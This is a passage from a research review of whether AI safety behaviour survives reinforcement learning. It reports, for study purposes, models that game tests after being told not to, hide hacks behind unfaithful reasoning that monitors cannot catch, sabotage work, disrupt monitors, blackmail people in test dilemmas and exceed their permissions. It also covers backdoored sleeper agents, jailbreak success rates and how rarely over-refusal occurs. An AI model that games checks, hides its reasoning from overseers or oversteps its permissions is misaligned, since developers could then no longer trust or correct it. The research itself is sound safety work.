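| UniReason-14B | Reinforcement learning | Qwen3 | Qwen3-14B-Base |

Huan and colleagues list the starting point of the R1-distilled Qwen model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to 63% of the BeaverTails prompts in Cho and colleagues' tests. That rate is also hard to reconcile with a baseline below 5%, even allowing for the different benchmark.

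Huan and colleagues' measurements suggest that UniReason stayed close to Qwen3-14B-Base, the model it was actually trained from. Its KL divergence from that model was 0.084 on mathematics problems and 0.019 on instruction-following prompts. A model that they fine-tuned on another model's solutions to the same problems diverged by 0.372 and 0.283. These figures are per token, so the total divergence over a long response can still reach many nats. Even so, they make it more likely that UniReason inherited its willingness to answer harmful requests from the base model than that it acquired this willingness during 140 steps of training on mathematics.

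The comparison for s1.1 is sound because its developers trained it from the model that Yong and Bach used as the baseline. After supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 reasoning examples, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the requests. This is strong evidence that supervised fine-tuning on harmless material can remove refusals, but it is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

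When the training methods are considered separately, Yong and Bach's results conflict much less with studies that found no drift. Cho and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point and found little average change in safety after reinforcement learning but a large loss after supervised fine-tuning. They found no statistically significant increase in harm from reinforcement learning, but with only six models, their test could easily have missed a moderate one.

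The difference probably comes from whose text the model learns from, as in the earlier studies of forgetting. The examples used to train s1.1 came from another model and always work towards an answer.

### Neutral training that still weakened refusal

Reinforcement learning can erode refusals even when the reward has nothing to do with harmful requests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used GRPO to train two models on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and both were trained with the same reward. The model whose pretraining had ended with ordinary web text lost far more of its refusals than the one whose pretraining had ended with safety data.

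How much safety seems to survive also depends on the test. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) examined Qwen and Llama models that had learned to refuse harmful requests before reinforcement learning taught them to use a search tool. Given a plain harmful request, the trained models mostly still refused or searched for something harmless. But when a small change to the prompt triggered a search, they made a series of harmful searches. Their searches scored lower on safety than the original models' at all five positions in the series. Safety declined under both PPO and GRPO, but more under GRPO.

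This reward was less neutral towards safety than it looked, because it reinforced searching in response to a question, and refusing a harmful request partly means not searching. A test with plain requests did not reveal this conflict because the model usually refused before its new habit of searching took effect.

Safety-related behaviour can also improve during such training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) followed OLMo-3, an open model with public checkpoints, through RLVR. It measured outputs that resemble instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The final checkpoint produced fewer of these outputs than the supervised checkpoint did, although the rate peaked near step 200 before falling.

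The peak is also the least certain part of the curve, because the two language models judging the outputs agreed on only 55% of them at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. This benchmark measures something quite different from refusal, so the result doesn't contradict the Countdown experiment. Together, the two results fit the earlier linear example, in which training on one input could raise or lower the prediction for another.

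### Repair with fifty safety examples

If neutral training removes a habit only as a side effect, a small amount of training that favours the habit might be enough to keep it. Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples used for s1.1 and repeated the fine-tuning from the same Qwen model. In each added example, the model works through a usage policy and refuses a harmful request. The share of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and science. With a Llama model, the same addition reduced the share from 81.7% to 8.1%.

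The repaired model was less robust when users tried to get around its refusals. Three standard attacks on the same requests succeeded 14% to 17% of the time, and a more varied set of jailbreaks succeeded 19.7% of the time. About 37% of its safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, so the model had learned to refuse despite these sentences more than to stop producing them.

The repair supports the view that the original training was neutral towards safety rather than opposed to it. The model could refuse harmful requests without losing any score on mathematics, so a few examples could restore its safety. But Yong and Bach tested this only with supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning that rewards violations, safety examples would have to counteract the reward at every step.

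### When breaking the rules earns the reward

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. Flaws in these tasks let a model pass the tests without solving the problem. Some models learned about the flaws from their prompts, others from synthetic documents that the researchers added to earlier training. Once the models learned to exploit the flaws, they also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious users or pretending to be aligned. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior beyond the training tasks "emergent misalignment".

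Outside researchers don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rebuilt the experiment with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. They made a set of programming contests vulnerable to the same three kinds of exploit. In one version, they described the exploits in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on some 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits and didn't mention them in the prompt.

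When the prompt described the exploits, the team tried β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to hack with most of these values, despite the instruction, and a lower β made them learn faster. With documents alone and β = 0, both Olmo models learned to hack reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The closed-form optimum suggests why these penalties failed. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and the team had chosen problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time. Honest work earned less than 0.08 points on average, so a successful hack earned about 3.9 points more. At β = 0.02, that difference shifts the log-odds towards hacking by about 196 nats. Keeping a hack that starts at one in a million from passing even odds would take a β of about 0.28, fourteen times as large. These figures are rough because the training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of responses,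 but even one unit of reward shifts the log-odds by 50 nats at β = 0.02.

Misalignment spread much less consistently than hacking. Golechha and colleagues used six tests from the Anthropic study and averaged the results into one score. They replaced the original judges with a stricter one that did not count confused or meaningless answers as misaligned. For runs that learned to hack, the table shows that average and the scores on the two tests that contributed most to it. For the prompted version, it includes only the runs with the most serious misbehaviour.

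| Model | How it learned of the exploits | β | Average score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 0 | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 0.02 | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 0 | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 0 | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 0 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 0 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
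| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 0 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 0 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Only the first two rows compare the same model with and without a penalty. The penalty had little effect on hacking or its spread in that comparison, though this is only one pair of runs.

Not all of this misbehaviour came from hacking. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way after removing the flaws from the tests. In the experiment with documents, the smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misalignment even without the flaws, which makes the increase in its hacking runs less certain. For the larger Olmo model and GPT-OSS-120B, reading the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning. In the prompted version, the team trained the comparison models only at β = 0.02, so the runs at β = 0 have no exact match.

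The team usually tested a model just after its hacking peaked. In some longer runs, the reward rose as the model learned to hack, collapsed almost to zero, and then rose again as the model relearned hacking more robustly. The team has no explanation for this pattern. A developer who tested a model during the collapse might have concluded that it had stopped hacking for good.

### What the penalty did to the written reasoning

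In June 2026 UK AISI published a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*, on an odd difference it had noticed between runs with and without a KL penalty. In three pairs of runs, Olmo 32B learned to hack both with the penalty (β = 0.02) and without it. The model's written reasoning usually described the hack when there was no penalty, but with the penalty the model often wrote as though it were trying to solve the problem and then submitted a hack. The team calls such reasoning unfaithful.

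About 70% of Qwen2.5-32B's reasoning was unfaithful without a penalty, and nearly all of it was unfaithful with one, though the team trained the model only once in each condition. The penalty made up only 2% to 3% of the training loss.

The team's explanation is that the model could carry out these hacks without first reasoning about them. The reward depended on the code, so the reasoning could change without lowering the score. The penalty then pulled the reasoning back towards the reference model's usual style of working through the problem. When the team applied the penalty only to the code, unfaithful reasoning fell by about half.

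The penalised optimum does not obviously predict this. Suppose the reference model hacks with an openly stated plan in 50 of every million responses, and without mentioning the hack in one of every million. Both kinds of response earn the same reward, so the optimum preserves their ratio, and 98% of hacks should still be openly planned. The runs without a penalty suggest that openly planned hacks were indeed more common for Olmo.

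The unfaithful reasoning may arise because the GRPO penalty compares each token with the reference model separately. A sentence that announces a hack is unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty lowers its probability. The sentence also makes the hacked code that follows more likely under the reference model, which reduces the divergence later in the response, but the gradient for the sentence leaves out this reduction. Subtracting the log-ratio of the whole response from the reward would include it. Training Olmo that way, with the same β, would show whether unfaithful reasoning comes from KL penalties in general or from this way of computing them.

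Developers who read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour could lose that safeguard by adding a KL penalty to keep the model's text readable. UK AISI therefore argues that companies which say they don't train on their models' reasoning should also disclose indirect pressures on it, such as a KL penalty. The team made the reasoning almost completely faithful by subtracting 0.5 from the reward when a judge found it unfaithful. The model still hacked, since a successful hack earned a reward of 4. A model might also learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest.

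Models with faithful reasoning scored about three times higher on the misalignment tests. One explanation is that a model that repeatedly writes out its intention to cheat learns something broader than one that memorises a trick. If so, the penalty may reduce the spread of misalignment while making the hacking harder to see. This evidence comes from easy exploits that worked on every problem, whereas a hack that required planning would pressure the model to reason about it, with or without a penalty.

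### Hacking that stayed narrow

In another experiment in 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wider range of coding tasks, many of which required more than one memorised trick. They used no KL penalty and no synthetic documents. Both models learned to hack reliably, and GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. The hacking carried over to some new tasks, especially those that resembled the training tasks or made the scoring obvious.

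Yet the models showed almost no broader misalignment. Their scores on the tests from the Anthropic study stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training. The researchers tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling GPT-OSS during training that hacking was evil and unacceptable. It hacked less for a while and then resumed, with no clear change in its results on the other tests.

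Both models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, so they were capable of it. The researchers suspect that their reinforcement learning taught techniques rather than a general disposition. The synthetic documents in the earlier experiments may also have taught models to associate hacking with a malicious character. The documents can't be the whole explanation, because Golechha and colleagues saw some misalignment in models that had only read about the exploits in a prompt.

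These experiments support a narrow version of the claim about opposed rewards. When a violation is rewarded much more than honest work, models learn to commit it, even if they have been told not to and a weak penalty is in place. Whether they lose other safe habits depends on the model, how it learned about the violation and perhaps what it wrote while committing it. The middle view allows for this variation, because the reward determines only the behaviour it scores.

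### Why disclosed incidents can't settle the question

Frontier laboratories disclosed several cases in 2026 in which their own agents had broken rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether a KL penalty failed in these cases because, as UK AISI notes, the companies have not made public whether they use one. Even if β were known, investigators would also need to know how often the reference policy changed, whether the behaviour earned reward, and whether the model behaved that way before reinforcement learning.

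Because of the same gap, developers cannot cite a well-behaved model as evidence that a penalty works unless they also publish how the model behaves when trained without the penalty.

### Comparing models with their own starting points

Developers could test this disagreement by training one safety-tuned model, using reinforcement learning alone, on two versions of the same coding problems, only one of which has tests the model could fool. Each version would need one run without a KL penalty and one with a penalty strong enough to have an effect, which in the UK experiments would have been a β closer to 0.3 than to 0.02. A fifth run, using supervised fine-tuning on another model's correct solutions, would show how much of any loss of safety comes from the training method.

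If the reward's direction matters most, then of the two models trained without a penalty, the one that can't fool the tests should keep most of its refusals and its honesty about code, while the other should lose at least its honesty about code. If distance from the starting model matters most, these habits should fade in proportion to the KL divergence, whichever version of the tests is used. The run with fallible tests and a strong penalty would test the critics' argument. Its outcome should depend on how rare the hack was in the starting model, which the developers could estimate by sampling before training.

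Scoring a sample of responses before training would also show whether the supposedly neutral reward is neutral. For example, a model that spends tokens considering whether a task is harmful may run out of tokens on long problems and score slightly lower.

Average safety scores can hide changes that cancel out. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares nearly 30 models with their initial checkpoints question by question, counting answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, but the method would also work for refusals. If training makes a model answer 100 requests it used to refuse and refuse 100 it used to answer, its refusal rate does not change, although the newly answered requests may be the dangerous ones.

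Testers would need several responses to each request, because a model that refuses a request 90% of the time will appear to have lost that refusal in 9% of comparisons between two single samples, even with no training in between. The requests should include plain ones, adversarial ones and tasks with tools, since the search models kept their refusals only on the plain requests. Testers should also avoid hinting that the model is being tested. In a small trial, Golechha and colleagues found that telling a hacking model it was under evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well.

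Frequent checkpoints would show whether a change lasts. When a model starts refusing less in a neutral run, researchers could also check whether its weight changes rotate as they did in the hacking runs Deng and colleagues studied.

Researchers could check the two doubtful comparisons in Yong and Bach's study without any new training, by giving the same 313 requests to Qwen3-14B-Base and to the R1-distilled model NVIDIA started from. If the R1-distilled model already answers as many harmful requests as Nemotron does, NVIDIA's long run did not cause the loss of refusals. If it answers far fewer, that run would be the clearest case so far of prolonged reinforcement learning removing refusals without a reward for doing so.

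## Whether safety instilled before reinforcement learning outlasts it

Developers can teach a model safe behaviour first and then train it only on tasks, or they can keep rewarding safe behaviour while it learns the tasks. Proponents of all three views accept that continued reward can work, but they disagree about whether safe behaviour taught only beforehand will last. If closeness to the reference model keeps a model safe, that behaviour should last as long as the model stays close. Critics of the KL penalty reply that making a violation a thousand times rarer in the reference model adds only 6.9 nats to the divergence a policy needs to make the violation certain. Proponents of the middle view predict that the behaviour will last until some task rewards the model for dropping it.

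The two-response example shows how the approaches differ. Suppose that a share s of the training prompts reward safety, so that the unsafe response loses c units of reward on them, and that it gains g units on all the others. If one tendency governs both kinds of prompt, the log-odds of the unsafe response at the penalised optimum are

$$L^*=L_0+\frac{(1-s)\,g-s\,c}{\beta}$$

where L₀ is the log-odds at the start. Planting lowers L₀ once. Maintaining changes the fraction, and can reverse its sign.

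With g = 1, β = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.001, the optimal model is unsafe 96% of the time if no prompts reward safety. If 5% of prompts reward safety, the unsafe rate is still 89% when c is 1 but falls to 8% when c is 10. When c is 19, the two rewards cancel and the model stays at its starting probability. If the other tasks are neutral (g = 0), any positive c makes the model safer. A small share of safety prompts can therefore be enough when the other tasks are neutral, but far too small when those tasks reward violations. The formula assumes that the model treats both kinds of prompt alike, whereas a real model may learn to behave well only on prompts that reward safety.

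### Rehearsing old lessons

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares the two approaches in small networks. The networks first learned from people to follow a constraint, then trained in a "sandbox" that rewarded only finishing the task. Some kept training on all their earlier lessons during the second stage, a technique called replay. After 3,000 rounds in the sandbox, one network with replay broke the constraint 12% of the time, up from less than 0.1%. Networks without replay went from below 0.7% to 99.9% in 500 rounds. At all four learning rates tested, they passed 99% within five exposures to each situation.

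Replay also preserves bad lessons. When 2,000 sandbox rounds came first, the network with full replay still broke the constraint about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of human lessons. The sandbox made up 9% of the network's total experience, so its behaviour roughly matched the proportions of what it had seen. This is close to how a Bayesian learner counts observations, regardless of order, whereas without replay recent lessons displace older ones.

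Language models have far more capacity than these networks and don't forget everything that a later training stage leaves out. But ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks resembles the version without replay, because the earlier safety examples no longer contribute to the gradient.

### Planting with no reinforcement learning afterwards

*Alignment Pretraining* reports some of the largest effects of instilling safety early, measured in models that never went through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave well although misbehaving would help them. Each model then answered questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. The added text cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions that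 had matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents.

The models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which included about 176,000 safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them.

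A third model makes the 25-point gap harder to interpret. It was trained on a similar quantity of documents about AIs that misbehave, and before fine-tuning it chose the misaligned option 51% of the time. After the same fine-tuning, it misbehaved less than the model trained on no extra documents, but more than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on documents about such dilemmas, regardless of what the AI in them chooses.

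Fine-tuning without safety examples is a harder test. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had base models write structured analyses of both harmful and ordinary requests, covering the goal, the relevant knowledge and the likely consequences. They then trained each model on about 200 million tokens of its own filtered output before any fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful requests and jailbreaks that succeeded against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after fine-tuning with either half or none of the examples about safety.

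| Training before fine-tuning | Half safety examples | No safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Safety pretraining data | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| Documents from *Alignment Pretraining* | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| Safety mid-training | 5.5% | 7.6% |

The two middle methods helped when fine-tuning included safety examples, but were worse than using neither when it didn't. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since the fine-tuning examples came from different models in different rows, and the *Alignment Pretraining* documents concern deception and power-seeking rather than harmful requests. The results still show that a tendency instilled earlier can depend heavily on what the next stage contains. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety in its pretraining largely kept it through fine-tuning, but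 was less capable in general than a model that received safety training afterwards.

### Planting followed by training on tasks

Zhao and colleagues also ran GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model. A run on 5,000 general prompts ended 13.2 points less safe than a run in which half the data concerned safety when both started from the raw base model. The difference was 1.4 points when they started from the mid-trained model.

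These figures compare the final results of two runs, so they don't measure how much safety was lost during training. With safety data in the run, the mid-trained model finished 5.9 points ahead of the other. Without it, the same figures imply a lead of about 17.7 points. Instilling safety beforehand therefore mattered more when the run had no safety data, because that data made up much of the difference between a good start and a poor one. But 5,000 prompts is a short run compared with the 136,000 problems in NVIDIA's prolonged training, and the reward on general prompts probably did little to encourage unsafe behavior.

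OpenAI's midtraining experiment tested whether instilled tendencies survive heavier training. It compared a copy of the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, a copy trained on documents about badly behaved ones, and a control. The first two were each trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The table shows what remained of the tendencies on each test.

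| Test after reasoning training | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, matching documents | Good-AI copy best, then control, then bad-AI copy |
| Multiple choice, from a textbook | Same order, smaller differences |
| Blackmail scenario | Good-AI copy better than bad-AI copy |
| Difficult trade-offs affecting human well-being | Bad-AI copy better than good-AI copy |
| Five other conversational tests | Good-AI and bad-AI copies similar |
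| Collusion between agents; falsifying logs | Good-AI copy best |
| Checking a long document | Good-AI copy worst |
| Average of all agentic tests | No significant difference |

On every conversational test, both copies, including the one trained on the bad documents, scored at least as well as the control. This again suggests that familiarity with the subject helps, whatever moral the documents teach. OpenAI similarly explains that the documents may make such failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour from fewer examples during reinforcement learning.

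In this experiment, 340 million tokens of stories about AI weren't enough to produce a broad difference at the end of a reasoning pipeline. The agentic results don't establish whether reinforcement learning removed a planted tendency or the tendency never extended to the behavior those tests measure.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found much better persistence in agents. It measures persistence on a scale where 0 means that later helpfulness training fully reversed the safety training and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. Most of the safety gain survived for every model and both penalty strengths tested. The penalty can't explain this. In each stage it tied the model to the version that entered that stage, with the same strength, yet the first stage changed the model much more than the second. If the penalty had held the model in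 place, it should have limited the change in both stages. This favours the explanation that the helpfulness reward conflicted little with safety.

### Claude through harmlessness training

Anthropic has tested instilling safety before reinforcement learning, using a setup closer to its production training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that the behaviour came mostly from pretraining and that later safety training had failed to discourage it. That training had consisted mainly of chat, while the dilemmas involved using tools. In one version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, possibly because the model had learned to associate safe behaviour with the Claude character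 rather than with the situation.

Training on about 10,000 examples of Claude declining to misbehave in the dilemmas themselves reduced the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of data in which a user, rather than Claude, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude advises them. They also worked on the base model directly, where documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave), mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

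To see whether such gains last, the team ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitutional documents, and two of these also had high-quality fine-tuning, either on harmless behaviour or on questions about the model's values. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the better-aligned versions kept their lead throughout the run, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in behaving admirably. The version not trained on the constitutional documents also improved but did not catch up.

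This is good evidence that instilling safety before reinforcement learning and maintaining it during training have benefits that add together. It is weak evidence that safety instilled beforehand lasts without maintenance, because the team chose reinforcement learning environments that targeted harmlessness, so the reward pushed all four versions in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

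Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, where Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed up to 96% of the time. But Sonnet 4.5 reached its near-zero rate by training on similar dilemmas, and it still misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. A developer who measured persistence only on that test could conclude that a model has a lasting safe disposition when it has only learned to handle similar dilemmas.

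### Safety as five per cent of the run

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI also tested maintenance directly, by replacing 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A control model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the ordinary mixture. The model trained with the added conversations did better than the control on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for multiple testing, 30 of the gains and three losses were statistically significant.

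Two controls make the result more convincing. When the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten tests improved significantly, so the topics alone don't explain the gains. When they used only conversations about health, scores still rose on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these gave the model coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, and its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Good behavior learned from health conversations had carried over to coding, the reverse of emergent misalignment, although the model was still far from reliable. Part of the wider gain came with more caution, since refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

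By the formula at the start of this section, 5% should be enough if the rest of the mixture is close to neutral. The experiment is consistent with this, but doesn't show what would happen if the other tasks strongly rewarded violations. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) examines tasks in which an agent can get more reward by exceeding its permissions, although it knows the rules and could finish the task within them. Before training, the agent completed tasks safely in 72.9% of attempts. Reinforcement learning on the task reward alone cut this to 25.0%. When training also penalized every episode that contained a violation, the rate rose to 91.7%, and the agent got more legitimate work done than before training.

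The starting model in that experiment already behaved safely most of the time, so its safety was instilled before reinforcement learning, and training on the task reward removed most of it. The penalty applied to the same tasks that gave the model an incentive to behave unsafely, so the model couldn't learn to be safe on some tasks and unsafe on others. Developers can't always apply such a penalty, because it requires a program that recognises each violation.

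Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested whether behaviour learned during reinforcement learning withstands later training. They took one model that had received the beneficial-trait training and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned both to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
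|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour in the second model. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show that the beneficial traits were responsible. The first model had missed all of the reinforcement learning, including the ordinary 95%, and long training of any kind might make a model harder to change. They had trained a suitable control for the earlier comparison but didn't use it here.

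### The pull of pretraining

Some researchers doubt that fine-tuning changes models deeply. According to *Alignment Pretraining*, Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that language models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. They called this alignment elasticity, and their evidence suggests that it is stronger in larger models and with more data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes the same work as showing that additional fine-tuning quickly erases earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust.

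Elasticity should protect a safety prior that developers put into pretraining on a large enough scale, but if they add safety later, further training may uncover whatever the pretraining data taught. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened with blackmail. The documents that developers add between pretraining and fine-tuning are an intermediate case, since they look like pretraining text but are few in number. Even for the rather small models in *Alignment Pretraining*, 340 million tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total.

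### When two per cent of the examples disagree

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) found that it can take very little to reverse such a tendency. In its experiments, models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, and could either pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter whose rules never mention cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice. In later cases where the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained instead on text about profit-seeking dispatchers picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. These first results match what the middle view predicts when the fine-tuning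 examples favor neither choice.

Next, the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew was right and the charter's choice was wrong. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Bayes' rule predicts a similar result, in which a few examples outweigh a much larger body of text. The 8,028 unchanged examples fit both motives equally well, so they add nothing to the log-odds between them. Suppose that a charter-follower would choose the cheapest crew by mistake in 5% of conflicts, and a profit-seeker would choose it in 95%. Each of the other 164 examples then shifts the log-odds toward the profit motive by 2.9 nats, for a total of about 480 nats. No plausible prior could outweigh that. For developers,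 this means a data set can decide between two motives even when 98% of its examples fit both.

The reinforcement learning result is harder to explain. The team rewarded another model, Gemma-4-26B, only on tasks where the charter and the price agreed. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by 8% over a control, compared with 34% after supervised fine-tuning. All the models trained this way ended up preferring the cheapest crew by a small majority. Both motives earned the same reward, so on the middle view the starting point should have determined which one the model ended up with.

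One possible explanation is that the two motives earned equal reward only for a model that never makes mistakes. Finding the lowest price takes one comparison, while applying the charter takes several steps in the right order. If a model finds the cheapest crew correctly 95% of the time but applies the charter correctly only 60% of the time, it earns an average of 0.35 more per task by following the profit motive. Supervised fine-tuning would not create this difference, because it supplies the right answer whichever method the model attempts. Baines and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It is supported by their finding that 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced the effect of the documents only slightly when the model could reason before answering. However, the model often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew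 anyway, which is evidence against the explanation. The team could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Safe behaviour is also often more complicated, because the model must both do the task and check that its method is acceptable. A weak model may therefore stop behaving safely on tasks where a stronger one would continue to.

Baines and colleagues also saw planted behaviour fade when later examples didn't require it. In a second setting, they taught models a fictional version of Python through documents, then fine-tuned them on code that used only half of its special rules. After 1,024 examples, use of the other rules had fallen at every model size, from 75% to 50% in the largest model and from 48% to 9% in the smallest. Most of the experiments used a single run per condition, and the team expects that frontier developers have better training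 methods.

### Unwanted tendencies that survive

The same questions apply to harmful tendencies. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (early 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on documents that said Claude often games its rewards but did not show it doing so. After minimal reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, a Haiku model tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model not trained on the documents.

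More realistic training removed the worst of these effects. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or nearly zero, and the increase in deception disappeared in all but one version of the training, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Milder effects, such as telling users what they wanted to hear about politics, sometimes remained, and tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses, which is also the usual explanation for why it causes less forgetting. On-policy training preserves a model's existing behavior, including behavior developers want to remove.

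In this experiment, the later reward favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it opposed the planted tendency. The reverse case is a model with a planted tendency toward safety that then trains on tasks that reward violations. If the two cases are symmetrical, developers can expect this training to remove most of the visible effect of their safety documents but leave traces.

However, fine-tuning can hide the effects of earlier training without removing them. In a further test, the team first used supervised fine-tuning to reduce reward-seeking to very low levels in all the models, then trained them in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. Every model hacked more, but those trained on the documents long before showed substantially more reward-seeking than the others. Perhaps safety instilled early can also remain hidden and return when a later reward favours it, though nobody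 has tried this.

In the best-known case of persistence, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into language models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and the behaviour persisted through safety training. It appeared only when the prompt contained a particular cue. Training prompts without the cue never elicit such behaviour, so the reward cannot discourage it. A safe habit that matters only in rare situations is protected in the same way during a run that never creates those situations.

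### Following the gap through a long run

Most of these experiments lack a condition that another one includes. Kutasov and colleagues tracked instilled safety through reinforcement learning, but the reward also favored safety. OpenAI used a reward with no safety component, but the instilled tendency had no clear effect on realistic tests. Baines and colleagues controlled the conflict precisely, but they used an invented world, and their run with reasoning lasted only 256 steps.

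A developer could test whether safety instilled before reinforcement learning lasts by making four versions of one base model, covering every combination of safety training beforehand (or none) and safety rewards during reinforcement learning (or none). Each version would train for thousands of steps, once on tasks where violations don't increase reward and once on tasks where they do. Before reinforcement learning starts, the versions with safety training would have to behave measurably better on realistic agent tasks, because otherwise there would be no effect to see fade. A fifth version should train on documents that cover the same subjects as the safety training but show the AI behaving badly, to separate the effect of learning safe behavior from the effect of familiarity with the subjects.

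The gap in safety between models with and without safety training before reinforcement learning should show whether that training lasts. If the early training only delays the effect of the reward, the gap should shrink as the run lengthens on tasks that reward violations, and doubling the run should shrink it further. If the early training determines which of several equally rewarded motives the model learns, the gap should level off or widen on the neutral tasks. Safety rewards should narrow the gap in the situations they cover by making the less safe model safer, so the situations they leave out offer a more informative comparison.

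At the end, the developer could fine-tune every version on the same small set of harmful examples, because two models with equal scores may differ in how quickly they lose their safe behavior, as Hu and colleagues' models did. All the versions would have had equally long reinforcement learning, so comparing them would also show whether the resistance that Jagadeesh and colleagues found came from rewarding good traits or from the length of the run.
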